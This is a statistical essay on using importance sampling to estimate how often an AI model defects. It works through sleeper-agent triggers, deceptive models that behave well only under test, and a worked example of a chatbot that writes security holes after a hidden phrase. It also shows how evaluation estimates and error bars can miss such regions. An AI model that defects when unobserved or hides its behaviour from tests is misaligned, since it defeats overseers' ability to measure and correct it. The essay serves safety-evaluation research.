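# Unbiasedness and coverage when importance sampling is used to estimate how often an AI model defects

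## Importance sampling, its unbiasedness guarantee and what defection means

Importance sampling is a statistical method for estimating a quantity under one probability distribution with samples from another. It is best known for estimating the probability of rare events. The analyst samples from a distribution under which the event happens often, then multiplies each sample by a correction factor so that the estimate still applies to the original distribution. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) traces its use for small probabilities back to nuclear shielding calculations in 1950. AI researchers have recently begun using it to estimate how often a language model will do something harmful that ordinary testing almost never brings out.

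Under a mild condition, importance sampling is guaranteed to give estimates that are correct on average over every possible repetition of the test. But a tester usually runs the test only once. If the model misbehaves in a region where the tester's samples almost never fall, that one estimate can be far too low even though the guarantee holds.

### Failures rarer than the test budget

In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI replays recent ChatGPT conversations and has an unreleased model write the next reply. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations but does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, the chance of seeing none in a run of one million is $(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 90%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating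 Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. At one billion queries a day, the same failure would happen about 100 times daily.

Some notation helps. Let $p$ be the target distribution, the distribution of inputs under which the tester wants the failure probability. Let $f(x)=1$ if the model fails on input $x$ and $f(x)=0$ otherwise. The quantity to estimate is

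$$\mu = \sum_x f(x)\,p(x).$$

Naive sampling draws $n$ inputs from $p$ and reports the fraction that fail. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-\mu)^n$, or roughly $e^{-n\mu}$. When $\mu$ is far below $1/n$, the estimate is almost always zero, so we cannot use it to tell whether $\mu$ is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. In his lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) shows that the relative error of the naive estimate is about $1/\sqrt{n\mu}$. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about $100/\mu$ samples, or $10^{11}$ when $\mu=10^{-9}$.

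The University of Arizona lecture notes *Importance sampling* describe a random walk that starts at 0 and drifts downward by 1 per step on average, and ask how often it leaves the interval from −5 to 10 at the top. A million naive simulations produced no such exit. With importance sampling, a million simulations of a walk without the drift, reweighted afterwards, gave a probability of $6.74\times10^{-10}$, with an error of about 5%.

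Probabilities this small matter for AI partly because a change in a model's inputs can make its worst behaviour much more likely. Wu and Hilton (2024) give this as their motive in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

### The estimator and its proof

Let $q$ be the proposal, the distribution from which the tester actually draws. The importance sampling estimate is

$$\hat\mu_q=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},\qquad x_i\sim q.$$

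The ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is the importance weight. If $q$ produces an input twice as often as $p$ does, each appearance of that input counts half. The proof that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over all repetitions of the whole run, takes three lines. Every draw has the same expected value, so one draw is enough:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_q[\hat\mu_q] &= \sum_{x:\,q(x)>0} q(x)\,f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\\
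&= \sum_{x:\,q(x)>0} f(x)\,p(x)\\
&= \sum_{x} f(x)\,p(x)=\mu.
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line cancels $q$. The third holds only if inputs with $q(x)=0$ contribute nothing to $\mu$, which is the argument's only assumption.

Suppose there are just four possible inputs, and the model fails on two of them.

| Input | $p$ | Fails? | $q$ | Weight $p/q$ | Value of one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | no | 0.20 | 4.5 | 0 |
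| b | 0.07 | no | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 |
| c | 0.02 | yes | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| d | 0.01 | yes | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The true failure probability is 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. Under $q$, a draw is a hit (it lands on a failure) 60% of the time, and the average value of a draw is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.025, which is also 0.03. The five draws d, a, c, d, d would average (0.025 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.025 + 0.025)/5 = 0.035.

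The third line of the proof uses the support condition, which requires $q(x)$ to be above zero wherever $p(x)$ is above zero and the failure occurs. $q$ can be zero on inputs where the model behaves well. In the table, $q$ could be zero on both a and b and the estimate would stay unbiased. If $q$ were zero on d, the estimate would average 0.02 instead of 0.03, and taking more draws would not correct the bias.

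The exact condition is hard to check because a tester does not know in advance where the failures are. The usual solution is to keep $q$ positive wherever $p$ is positive, which Owen calls a "safe harbour" because it works for any $f$. Angell and colleagues state their requirement in this stronger form. It is easy to meet. A defensive mixture, which draws from $p$ a fixed share of the time, meets it, and so does any proposal that gives every possible string some positive probability. The problem is that the requirement sets no minimum for that probability, so even $q(\text{d})=10^{-12}$ would satisfy it.

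### Variance and the perfect proposal

The variance of the estimate is $\sigma_q^2/n$, where

$$\sigma_q^2=\sum_x \frac{f(x)^2p(x)^2}{q(x)}-\mu^2=\sum_x\frac{\bigl(f(x)p(x)-\mu\,q(x)\bigr)^2}{q(x)}.$$

In the four-input example, $\sigma_q^2$ is 0.00135. Naive sampling has a per-draw variance of $\mu(1-\mu)=0.0291$, so it would need about 22 times as many draws for the same precision. Because $q$ is in the denominator of the first sum, the sum becomes very large wherever $q$ is tiny and the model fails with appreciable probability under $p$.

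The second form of the formula shows how to make the variance vanish. Every numerator is zero if

$$q^*(x)=\frac{f(x)\,p(x)}{\mu},$$

which is $p$ restricted to the failures and rescaled to sum to one. In the example $q^*$ would draw c two-thirds of the time and d one-third. Both weights would then be 0.03, so a single draw would return the exact answer.

That last fact is also why nobody can build $q^*$. Each hit under $q^*$ has weight $\mu$, so a tester who could compute one weight would already have the answer. A tester could sample from $q^*$ without knowing $\mu$ by drawing from $p$ and keeping only the failures, but each kept sample would take $1/\mu$ draws on average, and the method was meant to avoid drawing that many samples. Testers therefore have to approximate $q^*$. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, Hilton described the ideal as raising the probability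 of all the failures uniformly, and warned against concentrating on a very small subset of them, since the rest then carry enormous weights.

A proposal is also only good for estimating the quantity it was designed for. In one of Hesterberg's examples, shifting a normal distribution's mean to its 99th percentile cut the variance of the estimated tail probability by a factor of 37 compared with naive sampling. When the same draws were used to estimate the distribution's mean, the variance was 1,433 times that of naive sampling.

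### Unbiased estimates and estimates close to the truth

An unbiased estimate can be far from the true value in every run. Take naive sampling again, with $\mu=10^{-7}$ and a million draws. The estimate is unbiased. It is also consistent, meaning that it would converge on $10^{-7}$ if the tester kept adding draws for ever. But its variance is about $10^{-13}$, which gives a standard deviation of about $3\times10^{-7}$, or three times $\mu$. The estimate can only be zero, one in a million, two in a million and so on, so no run lands near $\mu$. About 90% of runs give zero, and most of the others give an estimate ten times too high. Unbiasedness means only that these errors cancel on average. PyApprox's *Importance Sampling for Rare Events*, a software tutorial, likewise says that an estimate of zero is technically unbiased but that any single experiment is useless.

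Low variance is not enough by itself either. A program that always prints zero has no variance, but it is neither unbiased nor consistent. Unbiasedness is useful when the standard deviation is small compared with $\mu$. If the standard deviation is a tenth of $\mu$, then by Chebyshev's inequality (a general bound on how often a random quantity strays from its mean), a run has at least a 75% chance of landing within 20% of the true value. A tester who knew $\sigma_q$ could therefore say how far to trust a single run.

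The tester does not know $\sigma_q^2$, because its formula includes terms for failures that the run never sampled, and can only estimate it from the inputs that the run did sample. The reliability of a single run depends on coverage, which is the probability that $q$ gives to a failure region compared with the number of samples, $n$. A region with $q$-probability far below $1/n$ can satisfy the support condition and still usually add nothing to the estimate.

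### The self-normalised version

Sometimes the tester can compute $p$ or $q$ only up to an unknown constant, so the weights are off by an unknown factor. The usual remedy divides by the sum of the weights, and the factor cancels:

$$\tilde\mu_q=\frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\,w(x_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i)},\qquad w(x)\propto\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

This estimate is consistent but biased, with a bias that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. It also needs the stronger support condition, because the denominator has to account for all of $p$, including the inputs that don't produce failures. The perfect proposal $q^*$ from the example doesn't work here, because every draw from it is a failure. The numerator and denominator are therefore equal, and the estimate is always 1, while the true value is 0.03.

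For rare events, the self-normalised estimate can be less accurate than naive sampling, even when its conditions hold. Hesterberg compared the methods on an event of probability 1% with 40 draws per run. With the proposal centred on the threshold, the mean squared error (in squared percentage points) was 0.068 for the ordinary importance sampling estimate, 2.475 for naive sampling and 4.14 for the self-normalised estimate. Hesterberg advises keeping the ordinary estimate for small probabilities.

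### Defection and ordinary failures

Everything so far applies to any kind of failure. For AI models, the kind of failure matters a good deal, because some failures may depend on whether anyone is testing the model.

The Alignment Research Center, a group that studies the theory of AI alignment, calls a behaviour catastrophic in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* if it must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth is catastrophic by this definition, while a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic. The centre is most concerned about a system that pretends to be benign, such as an engineering assistant that avoids suggesting a doomsday device during training but looks for a chance to suggest one when the harm would be real.

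Defection here means catastrophic behaviour that a model shows on some inputs but not others, for example only on inputs it classifies as real use rather than a test. The defection region $D$ is the set of inputs, or outputs, on which this happens. Anthropic used "defect" in much this way in a 2024 post on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to follow a dangerous hidden goal when a trigger appeared. The definition concerns only behaviour, so it applies equally to a model with a planted trigger phrase and a model with a long-range plan.

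Ordinary failures, $B$, are the ones testers expect, such as a chatbot giving in to a harmful request after some rewording. Testers have examples of these failures and can build a proposal that produces more, but they may have no examples of $D$. If $B$ and $D$ do not overlap and there are no other failures, then $\mu=p(B)+p(D)$, and a run can measure $p(B)$ very well while containing no information about $p(D)$.

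Current models may be able to condition their behaviour on being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and evaluation, the model labelled 5.4% of real traffic as evaluation, compared with 5.1% of replayed traffic and almost 100% of items from traditional test sets. This is evidence that the model can tell the difference, but it doesn't show that the model defects. In a 2026 post on its alignment blog, Anthropic cautioned that a model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation. Replaying conversations removes most of the cues that a conversation is a test, but it is naive sampling, so the floor of 1 in 200,000 applies.

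Alignment Research Center argues that even a deceptive model that is very good at spotting tests will sometimes be wrong, so its probability of catastrophe on test inputs should be small but higher than a benign model's. A good enough estimate of that probability would distinguish the two models, even if no tester ever found an input that triggered the behaviour.

### Deployment, target and proposal

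Importance sampling involves two distributions, $p$ and $q$. A claim about safety also involves the deployment distribution, which describes the inputs the model will receive after release. Nobody has these inputs in advance, so the tester picks a target $p$ to stand in for the deployment distribution. The weights correct for the difference between $q$ and $p$, but not for the difference between $p$ and the deployment distribution.

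Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper behind OpenAI's replay method, use one symbol for a failure rate on replayed conversations and another for the realised rate after release. The two rates can differ widely. For GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a web search. The realised rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated and the real environment, such as how the tools behaved. They estimate that with a perfect environment, stale conversations alone would have left errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

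Other researchers choose a target distribution that isn't meant to resemble deployment. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn random vectors into strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and measure how often these artificial prompts produce very long or repetitive replies. Their estimates for the same model vary substantially with the prompt distribution, and they warn against reading the estimates as rates in deployment.

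For defection, the target distribution $p$ could entirely miss the deployment inputs that matter. Alignment Research Center considers a system that expects to encounter a particular input that offers a good opportunity for harm, and that testers don't know about or can't produce. If $p$ gives that input no probability, an estimate of zero may be correct for $p$ but useless for predicting defection in deployment. Poor coverage is a separate problem, in which $p$ includes the dangerous inputs but $q$ rarely samples them. More samples can fix poor coverage, at least in principle.

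The $x$ in all these formulas can be either an input or a model's reply. Wu and Hilton sample over inputs and take the model's most likely output, so the input determines the output. Angell and colleagues fix one query and sample over the model's random replies. Their proposal is a less safe version of the same model, and the weight is the ratio of the probabilities that the two versions give to the same reply. The randomness of replies matters. When they put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, its most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but for 74% of them, at least one of 10,000 random replies was harmful.

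The two set-ups are mathematically equivalent because, as Hilton remarked, the random bits can be treated as part of the input, but in practice they miss different things. A study that fixes the query cannot find a defection region made up of queries that nobody asked. If a study takes only the most likely output, it can miss a model that misbehaves at random, at some constant low rate on every input. Alignment Research Center also notes that this rate could be low enough that the behaviour never appears in training, but high enough that it eventually happens over a much longer deployment.

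## A worked example of a defection region the proposal almost never samples

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot will fail in ordinary use. Its testers know about one kind of failure, in which a user rewords a harmful request until the chatbot complies. These ordinary failures, $B$, have probability $p(B)=10^{-9}$. The testers have built a conversation generator that produces them half the time, so $q(B)=0.5$.

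The chatbot also defects by putting a serious security hole into the code it writes if a conversation opens with a certain three-word phrase. Nobody on the testing team has thought of that phrase. The conversations that open with it are the defection region $D$, with $p(D)=10^{-6}$ and $q(D)=10^{-12}$. The generator can reach a $q(D)$ this small just by giving each of the three words a probability of 1 in 10,000, given the words before it.

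The chatbot behaves well in all other conversations. The testers draw $n=10^6$ conversations from the generator. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the importance weight is constant within each region.

| Region | $p$ | $q$ | Value of one draw | Expected draws per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B$ | $10^{-9}$ | 0.5 | $2\times10^{-9}$ | 500,000 |
| $D$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{6}$ | 0.000001 |
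| Everything else | about 1 | about 0.5 | 0 | 500,000 |

The true failure probability is $\mu=10^{-9}+10^{-6}=1.001\times10^{-6}$. At a billion conversations a day, that is 1,001 failures a day, and 1,000 of them are defections.

### Every result the testers could get

Let $N_B$ and $N_D$ be the numbers of draws that land in $B$ and $D$. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu_q=\frac{2\times10^{-9}\,N_B+10^{6}\,N_D}{10^{6}}=2\times10^{-15}\,N_B+N_D.$$

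$N_B$ has a mean of 500,000 and a standard deviation of 500, so the first term is almost always within a fraction of a percent of $10^{-9}$. Each hit in $D$ adds exactly 1, because its weight happens to equal the number of draws. The last column below shows the standard error the testers would calculate from their own draws.

| Hits in $D$ | Chance | Estimate | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
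| 0 | 0.999999 | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-12}$ |
| 1 | $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | $5\times10^{-13}$ | 2 | 1.4 |

The average over all runs is correct, as the proof in the previous section requires:

$$0.999999\times10^{-9}+10^{-6}\times1\approx1.001\times10^{-6}.$$

But no run gives an answer near the truth. Even if all million draws landed in $B$, the estimate would be only $2\times10^{-9}$, 500 times too low. A single draw in $D$ raises it to at least 1, about a million times too high. If one draw lands in $D$ and another in $B$, the estimate is slightly above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

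*The Circus Example* tells a fable by the statistician Basu in which a circus statistician loses their job over an estimate like this. The circus owner wants the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one. The owner wants to weigh Sambo, an average elephant, and multiply by 50. The statistician insists on choosing the elephant at random, with a 99% chance of picking Sambo, and on using the unbiased estimate, which divides the chosen elephant's weight by its chance of selection. If Sambo is chosen, the estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If the big elephant Jumbo is chosen, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

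The owner's method works because the other elephants are much like Sambo. The chatbot's testers can't use a similar method because $D$ is nothing like $B$.

### The standard error is wrong too

In a typical run, about half the draws equal $2\times10^{-9}$ and the rest are zero. Their standard deviation is $10^{-9}$, so with $\sqrt n=1{,}000$ the standard error is $10^{-12}$, or 0.1% of the estimate. The testers would report a 95% confidence interval of about $0.998\times10^{-9}$ to $1.002\times10^{-9}$, which lies a million standard errors below the true value.

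The actual standard deviation follows from the variance formula:

$$\sigma_q^2=\frac{(10^{-9})^2}{0.5}+\frac{(10^{-6})^2}{10^{-12}}-\mu^2\approx 2\times10^{-18}+1.$$

Nearly all of the variance comes from $D$. Dividing the variance by $n$ and taking the square root gives a standard error of $10^{-3}$, which is a billion times the reported figure and about a thousand times $\mu$.

The testers' variance estimate is also unbiased. The squared standard error is $10^{-24}$ in the usual run and about 1 in a run with one hit, so it averages $10^{-6}$, the square of the true standard error, $10^{-3}$. Like the estimate of $\mu$, it's correct on average but wrong in every run. L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues note in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* that the relative variance is often harder to estimate than the mean. They also discuss the requirement that the outcomes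 contributing most to the answer must not be rare under the proposal. This example breaks that requirement because $D$ contributes 99.9% of $\mu$ but the proposal almost never samples it.

Choi and Glynn (2025) describe the same problem in general terms in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*. A poor proposal can produce many failures with moderate weights, and therefore a reassuringly low sample variance, before it draws any of the most probable failures, whose weights are huge. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) warns of this problem in safety tests of self-driving cars, where nobody can work out in advance which situations will make the software fail. Common checks on the weights would not help the chatbot's testers either. The effective sample size, which PyApprox uses to detect a few dominant weights, would be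 about 500,000 here, half the number of draws.

### Naive sampling with the same number of draws

If the testers had drawn a million conversations from $p$ instead, they would have sampled $D$ at least once with probability $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or 63%. About 37% of such runs give an estimate of zero, another 37% give $10^{-6}$, which is almost exactly right, and 18% give $2\times10^{-6}$. The standard deviation is about $10^{-6}$, which is a thousand times smaller than with importance sampling but still as large as $\mu$, so a single run gives a crude estimate. For a relative error of 10%, naive sampling would need $10^8$ draws and this proposal would need $10^{14}$.

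The proposal does suit its purpose. It measures $p(B)$ to within 0.1%, which would take $10^{15}$ draws with naive sampling. But the testers have lost a factor of a million on the total in exchange for a factor of a billion on the failures they expected.

### Tiny coverage and zero coverage

If $q(D)$ is instead exactly zero and everything else stays the same, the support condition fails and the estimator is biased, with an average of $10^{-9}$. A routine setting could cause this change. Many text generators can keep only the most likely words at each step, which would turn a probability of $10^{-12}$ into zero.

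The testers would almost certainly not notice. Suppose two teams use the same random numbers, one with $q(D)=10^{-12}$ and the other with $q(D)=0$. We can arrange for both teams to draw the same conversations unless the first team hits $D$, which happens in one run in a million. In every other run, they get the same estimate and standard error, so the results of one run are practically no help in telling which team has the guarantee.

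Neither estimator is useful for estimating $\mu$, but the biased one has the smaller root-mean-square error, a common measure that combines bias and random variation. Its error is about $10^{-6}$, almost all of it bias. The unbiased estimator's error is $10^{-3}$, because in rare runs it jumps to 1.

The support condition determines what each team's estimate would approach if the testers kept drawing forever. The first team's would converge on $1.001\times10^{-6}$, and the second team's would stay at $10^{-9}$. But the two estimates would typically begin to differ only after about $10^{12}$ draws, which would take 32 years at a thousand conversations a second.

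Statisticians have made this mistake too. According to *iterative importance sampling* (2017), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, they used to think of importance sampling as "exact" in some sense, and around 1990 many of them hoped to use it to correct the results of the new iterative samplers. The post calls this idea wrong, because the weights can be unbounded and the number of draws is always finite.

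### How many draws it takes to find $D$

The chance that $n$ draws all miss $D$ is

$$(1-q(D))^n\approx e^{-n\,q(D)}.$$

So $n$ must be of the order of $1/q(D)$ before the testers are likely to see anything. About $3/q(D)$ draws bring the chance of a miss down to 5%. Measuring $p(D)$ to within 10% takes about $100/q(D)$, because that is how many draws it takes to collect a hundred hits. Each hit adds $p(D)/(n\,q(D))$ to the estimate, so the rarer the hits, the larger the jump when one comes. With $p(D)=10^{-6}$ and a million draws:

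| $q(D)$ | Expected hits | Chance of missing $D$ | Amount one hit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.000001 | 99.9999% | 1 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.001 | 99.9% | $10^{-3}$ |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.1 | 90% | $10^{-5}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 37% | $10^{-6}$ |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 3 | 5% | $3.3\times10^{-7}$ |
| $10^{-4}$ | 100 | practically zero | $10^{-8}$ |

The chance of a miss doesn't depend on $p(D)$. If the phrase became a thousand times more common among real users, the chatbot would do a thousand times more damage, but the testers would be no more likely to find out. Importance sampling finds $D$ sooner than naive sampling only if $q(D)$ is larger than $p(D)$.

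According to Choi and Glynn, with too few draws the estimator in effect estimates the probability of a smaller event inside the intended one. In the example, that smaller event is $B$.

An estimate can be good even when the sample misses a region. In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that variance can be a misleading standard, because it can come from outcomes that almost no run will include. They prefer to judge an estimator by whether its estimate is close to the truth with high probability at a realistic sample size. In one of their experiments, on a random walk crossing a threshold, the part of the event that caused the excess variance had at most about two parts in 100 million of the total probability. A run of 10,000 draws had less than a 1% chance of sampling that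 part, and the estimates were still good.

They have a point about the standard deviation, which is $10^{-3}$ in the chatbot example, while the usual error is $10^{-6}$. And if $p(D)$ were $10^{-12}$, missing $D$ would make the estimate only 0.1% too low. But with $p(D)=10^{-6}$, the estimate fails their test as well, since nearly every run gives an estimate a thousand times too low. The testers could use this argument only if they knew that the regions they missed hold a negligible share of the failures, which is what they are trying to find out. Even a small share may not be reassuring if one defection does more harm than a thousand ordinary failures.

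### Averaging over many testers

Pooling results from many independent teams would almost certainly still miss $D$, even though the estimate is correct on average. If 1,000 teams each draw a million conversations from the same generator, that is equivalent to one run of a billion draws, and the chance that any of them hits $D$ is still only 0.1%. If none does, all the teams report the same wrong value of about $10^{-9}$, and pooling makes them more certain of it by shrinking the standard error to $3\times10^{-14}$.

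With a million teams, the chance of at least one hit is 63%. A single hit brings the overall average to the correct value, $1.001\times10^{-6}$. Averaging therefore works eventually, but it takes $10^{12}$ draws to do what naive sampling does with $10^6$. If the generator never produces the phrase, adding more teams doesn't help.

Giving the teams different proposals is much more effective than adding teams with the same one. If team $k$ uses proposal $q_k$, the chance that they all miss $D$ is about $e^{-n\sum_k q_k(D)}$. If one of the 1,000 teams draws from $p$ instead, the chance that at least one team hits $D$ rises from 0.1% to 63%.

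The teams must then combine their results carefully. Suppose one team finds one defection in $D$ and reports $10^{-6}$, while the other 999 report $10^{-9}$. The plain average is $2\times10^{-9}$, still 500 times too low. The usual practice of weighting results with smaller standard errors more heavily is worse, because it gives almost no weight to the team that found $D$. A better way is to treat all billion draws as a single sample from the average of the 1,000 proposals and recalculate the weights. That average gives $D$ a probability of about $10^{-9}$, so one hit among a billion draws adds the correct amount, $10^{-6}$, to the estimate.

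### Why a hit proves more than a low estimate

If a draw does land in $D$, the testers have a conversation in which the chatbot wrote a security hole, which they can read and run again. It proves that the chatbot can fail in this way, regardless of the weights or the support condition. The estimate of 1 is absurd, but the conversation is the most useful result the testers could get. Deleting the extreme weight as a glitch would return the estimate to $10^{-9}$. If the testers instead worked out which phrase was responsible, they could build a new generator that uses it a quarter of the time, and another million draws would measure $p(D)$ to within about 0.2%.

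The estimates have a similar asymmetry. An importance sampling estimate is never negative, and its average is never above $\mu$. Markov's inequality bounds how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its mean, so the chance of an estimate at least $k$ times too high is at most $1/k$. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that $\mu$ is at least a twentieth of the estimate, even when the support condition fails. Nothing similar limits how often an estimate can be too low, and in the chatbot example the estimate is a thousand times too low in 99.9999% of runs.

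An importance-sampling run with no defection should barely change a tester's suspicion that the chatbot has a region like $D$. Say that suspicion starts at 10%. The chance of seeing no defection is 0.999999 if the region exists and 1 if it doesn't, so by Bayes' rule the suspicion falls only to 9.99999%. A million naive draws with no defection would have cut it to about 4%.

A run without defections does limit $q(D)$, which is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. To turn this into a limit on $p(D)$, the tester needs a cap $C$ on the weights, which gives

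$$p(D)\le C\,q(D)\lesssim\frac{3C}{n}.$$

For naive sampling, $C$ is 1, and a million draws without a defection limit $p(D)$ to $3\times10^{-6}$. For the chatbot's generator, $C$ is at least a million, so the limit is 3 or more, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A defensive mixture would lower $C$.

Arief and colleagues also get an upper limit, by assuming something about the shape of the failure region. Their method first learns an outer boundary for the failures and then estimates the probability of everything inside it. The boundary is guaranteed to contain every failure if the region is "orthogonally monotone", meaning roughly that a failing situation still fails when any of its measurements becomes more extreme. This may be reasonable for the speeds and distances in a driving test, but a trigger phrase has no such structure, because changing one word can be enough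 to make the chatbot behave well again.

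## A two-sided tail event, the sample size it needs and the error bars that miss it

The chatbot's testers missed a trigger phrase that they knew nothing about. Importance sampling can fail in the same way on a textbook problem where nothing is hidden. Let $Z$ be a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and count it as a failure if $Z$ is above 3 or below −3.5. Anyone can look up the answer:

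$$\mu=P(Z>3)+P(Z<-3.5)=0.001350+0.000233=0.001583.$$

An analyst who wants to estimate $\mu$ by simulation might see that the most likely failures lie just above 3, and so draw from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Half the draws then land in the right tail. The importance weight of a draw is

$$w(x)=\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-3)^2/2}}=e^{4.5-3x},$$

which is at most 0.011 in the right tail and at least 3.3 million in the left.

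| Region | $p$ | $q$ | Average weight of a hit | Contribution to $\sum p^2/q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | 0.001350 | 0.5 | 0.0027 | 0.000008 |
| Below −3.5 | 0.000233 | $4.0\times10^{-11}$ | 5.8 million | 2,500 |

The left tail holds 15% of the failure probability but starts 6.5 standard deviations from the centre of the proposal. Multiplying out the densities shows that $p^2/q$ equals $e^9$ times the density of a normal distribution with mean −3, so the left tail adds $e^9\times P(N(-3,1)<-3.5)=8{,}103\times0.3085\approx2{,}500$ to the per-draw variance. This is a special case of a formula that Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, prove for shifted normal distributions in any number of dimensions.

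With a million importance-sampling draws, the chance of any hit in the left tail is about 1 in 25,000. A typical run gives an estimate of 0.001350 with a standard error of 0.0000025, or 0.18% of the estimate. The true value is 94 standard errors higher. A single hit in the left tail would add at least 3.3 to the estimate, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. A million naive draws would produce about 1,583 failures, 233 of them in the left tail, and a relative standard error of 2.5%. Importance sampling would need 1.6 million times as many draws to match that precision.

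### When reweighting is worse than naive sampling

Many experts would have chosen the same proposal, because a standard recipe based on large deviations theory finds the most likely way for a rare event to happen and moves the proposal there. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, showed that this recipe can fail badly. In their examples the event can happen in more than one way, and the proposal rarely samples the less likely ones. As the event gets rarer, the variance can shrink more slowly than that of naive sampling, and it can also grow or be infinite.

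A normal version shows when each of these things happens, apart from infinite variance. Take the average of $m$ independent standard normal variables, and count a failure if it is above $a$ or below $-b$, with $b>a$. The event gets rarer as $m$ grows. If the proposal moves the mean to $a$, the formula of Bai, Dieker and Lam gives a left-hand contribution of about $e^{m(a^2-(b-a)^2/2)}$, while the variance of naive sampling is about $e^{-ma^2/2}$. Comparing the exponents gives four cases:

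| $b/a$ | Variance as the event gets rarer |
|---|---|
| Below 2.41 | Grows |
| 2.41 to 2.73 | Shrinks, but more slowly than with naive sampling |
| 2.73 to 3 | Shrinks faster than with naive sampling, but not at the best possible rate |
| Above 3 | Shrinks at the best possible rate |

In the example, $b/a$ is only 1.17. With $m=4$, the thresholds of 3 and 3.5 are equivalent to 6 and 7 for a single normal variable. The variance per draw rises from 2,500 to about $7\times10^{14}$, while the variance of naive sampling falls to $10^{-9}$.

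But the left tail now holds only 0.13% of the failure probability, so a typical run that misses it has very little error. The tail's share keeps shrinking as $m$ grows, which is why the theory leaves it out. Bai, Huang and colleagues had cases like this in mind when they argued that variance can be too strict a standard. With thresholds of 3 and 3.5, however, missing the left tail causes a 15% error. There is no comparable reason to expect a defection region's share to shrink, because nothing ties $p(D)$ to the probability of the failures that the testers already know.

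Chan and Lai (2007) responded to these counterexamples in *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities* by mixing several shifted proposals. In the two-tail example, drawing half the time from a normal centred at 3 and half from one centred at −3.5 reduces the variance per draw from 2,500 to 0.000014, which is about 1/110 of the variance under naive sampling. The analyst has to know that there is a second tail to add the second component.

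Coverage can also be poor when there is only one way to fail. Bai and colleagues consider the event that $d$ independent normal variables all exceed a threshold, with a proposal centred on that threshold. Each variable then exceeds it half the time, so a draw is a hit with probability $2^{-d}$. With 40 variables that is $9\times10^{-13}$, slightly less than the trigger phrase's probability under the chatbot's generator. The analyst would at least notice this problem, because the run would contain no failures, whereas in the two-tail example half a million hits on the right make the run look successful.

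### The number of draws needed

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found a general answer to the question of how many draws are enough. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a rare event, the relevant distance is between the perfect proposal $q^*$, which is $p$ restricted to the failures, and the actual proposal $q$:

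$$L=\sum_x q^*(x)\,\log\frac{q^*(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The logarithm measures how badly $q$ under-represents a particular failure, and $L$ averages it over failures in the proportions in which they occur under $p$. About $e^L$ draws are necessary and sufficient for a small relative error, provided that the logarithm is nearly always close to its average. To state this exactly, let $r(X)=\log\bigl(q^*(X)/q(X)\bigr)$ for a failure $X$ drawn from $q^*$. For any $t\ge0$ and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

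$$
\begin{aligned}
n=e^{L+t}:&\quad \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat\mu_q}{\mu}-1\right|\le e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{P\bigl(r(X)>L+t/2\bigr)},\\
n=e^{L-t}:&\quad P\bigl(\hat\mu_q\ge(1-\delta)\mu\bigr)\le e^{-t/2}+\frac{P\bigl(r(X)\le L-t/2\bigr)}{1-\delta}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The theorem assumes independent draws and the support condition. It is informative only if the probabilities on the right-hand side are small, which requires $r(X)$ to vary little compared with $t$.

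The chatbot's defection region fits the theorem well when we consider it alone. The weight is constant within $D$, so $r$ always equals $\log 10^{12}$, or 27.6, and $e^L$ is $10^{12}$. A million draws correspond to $t=13.8$. The second inequality then gives at most a 0.1% chance that the estimate reaches half of $p(D)$, and the exact chance is one in a million.

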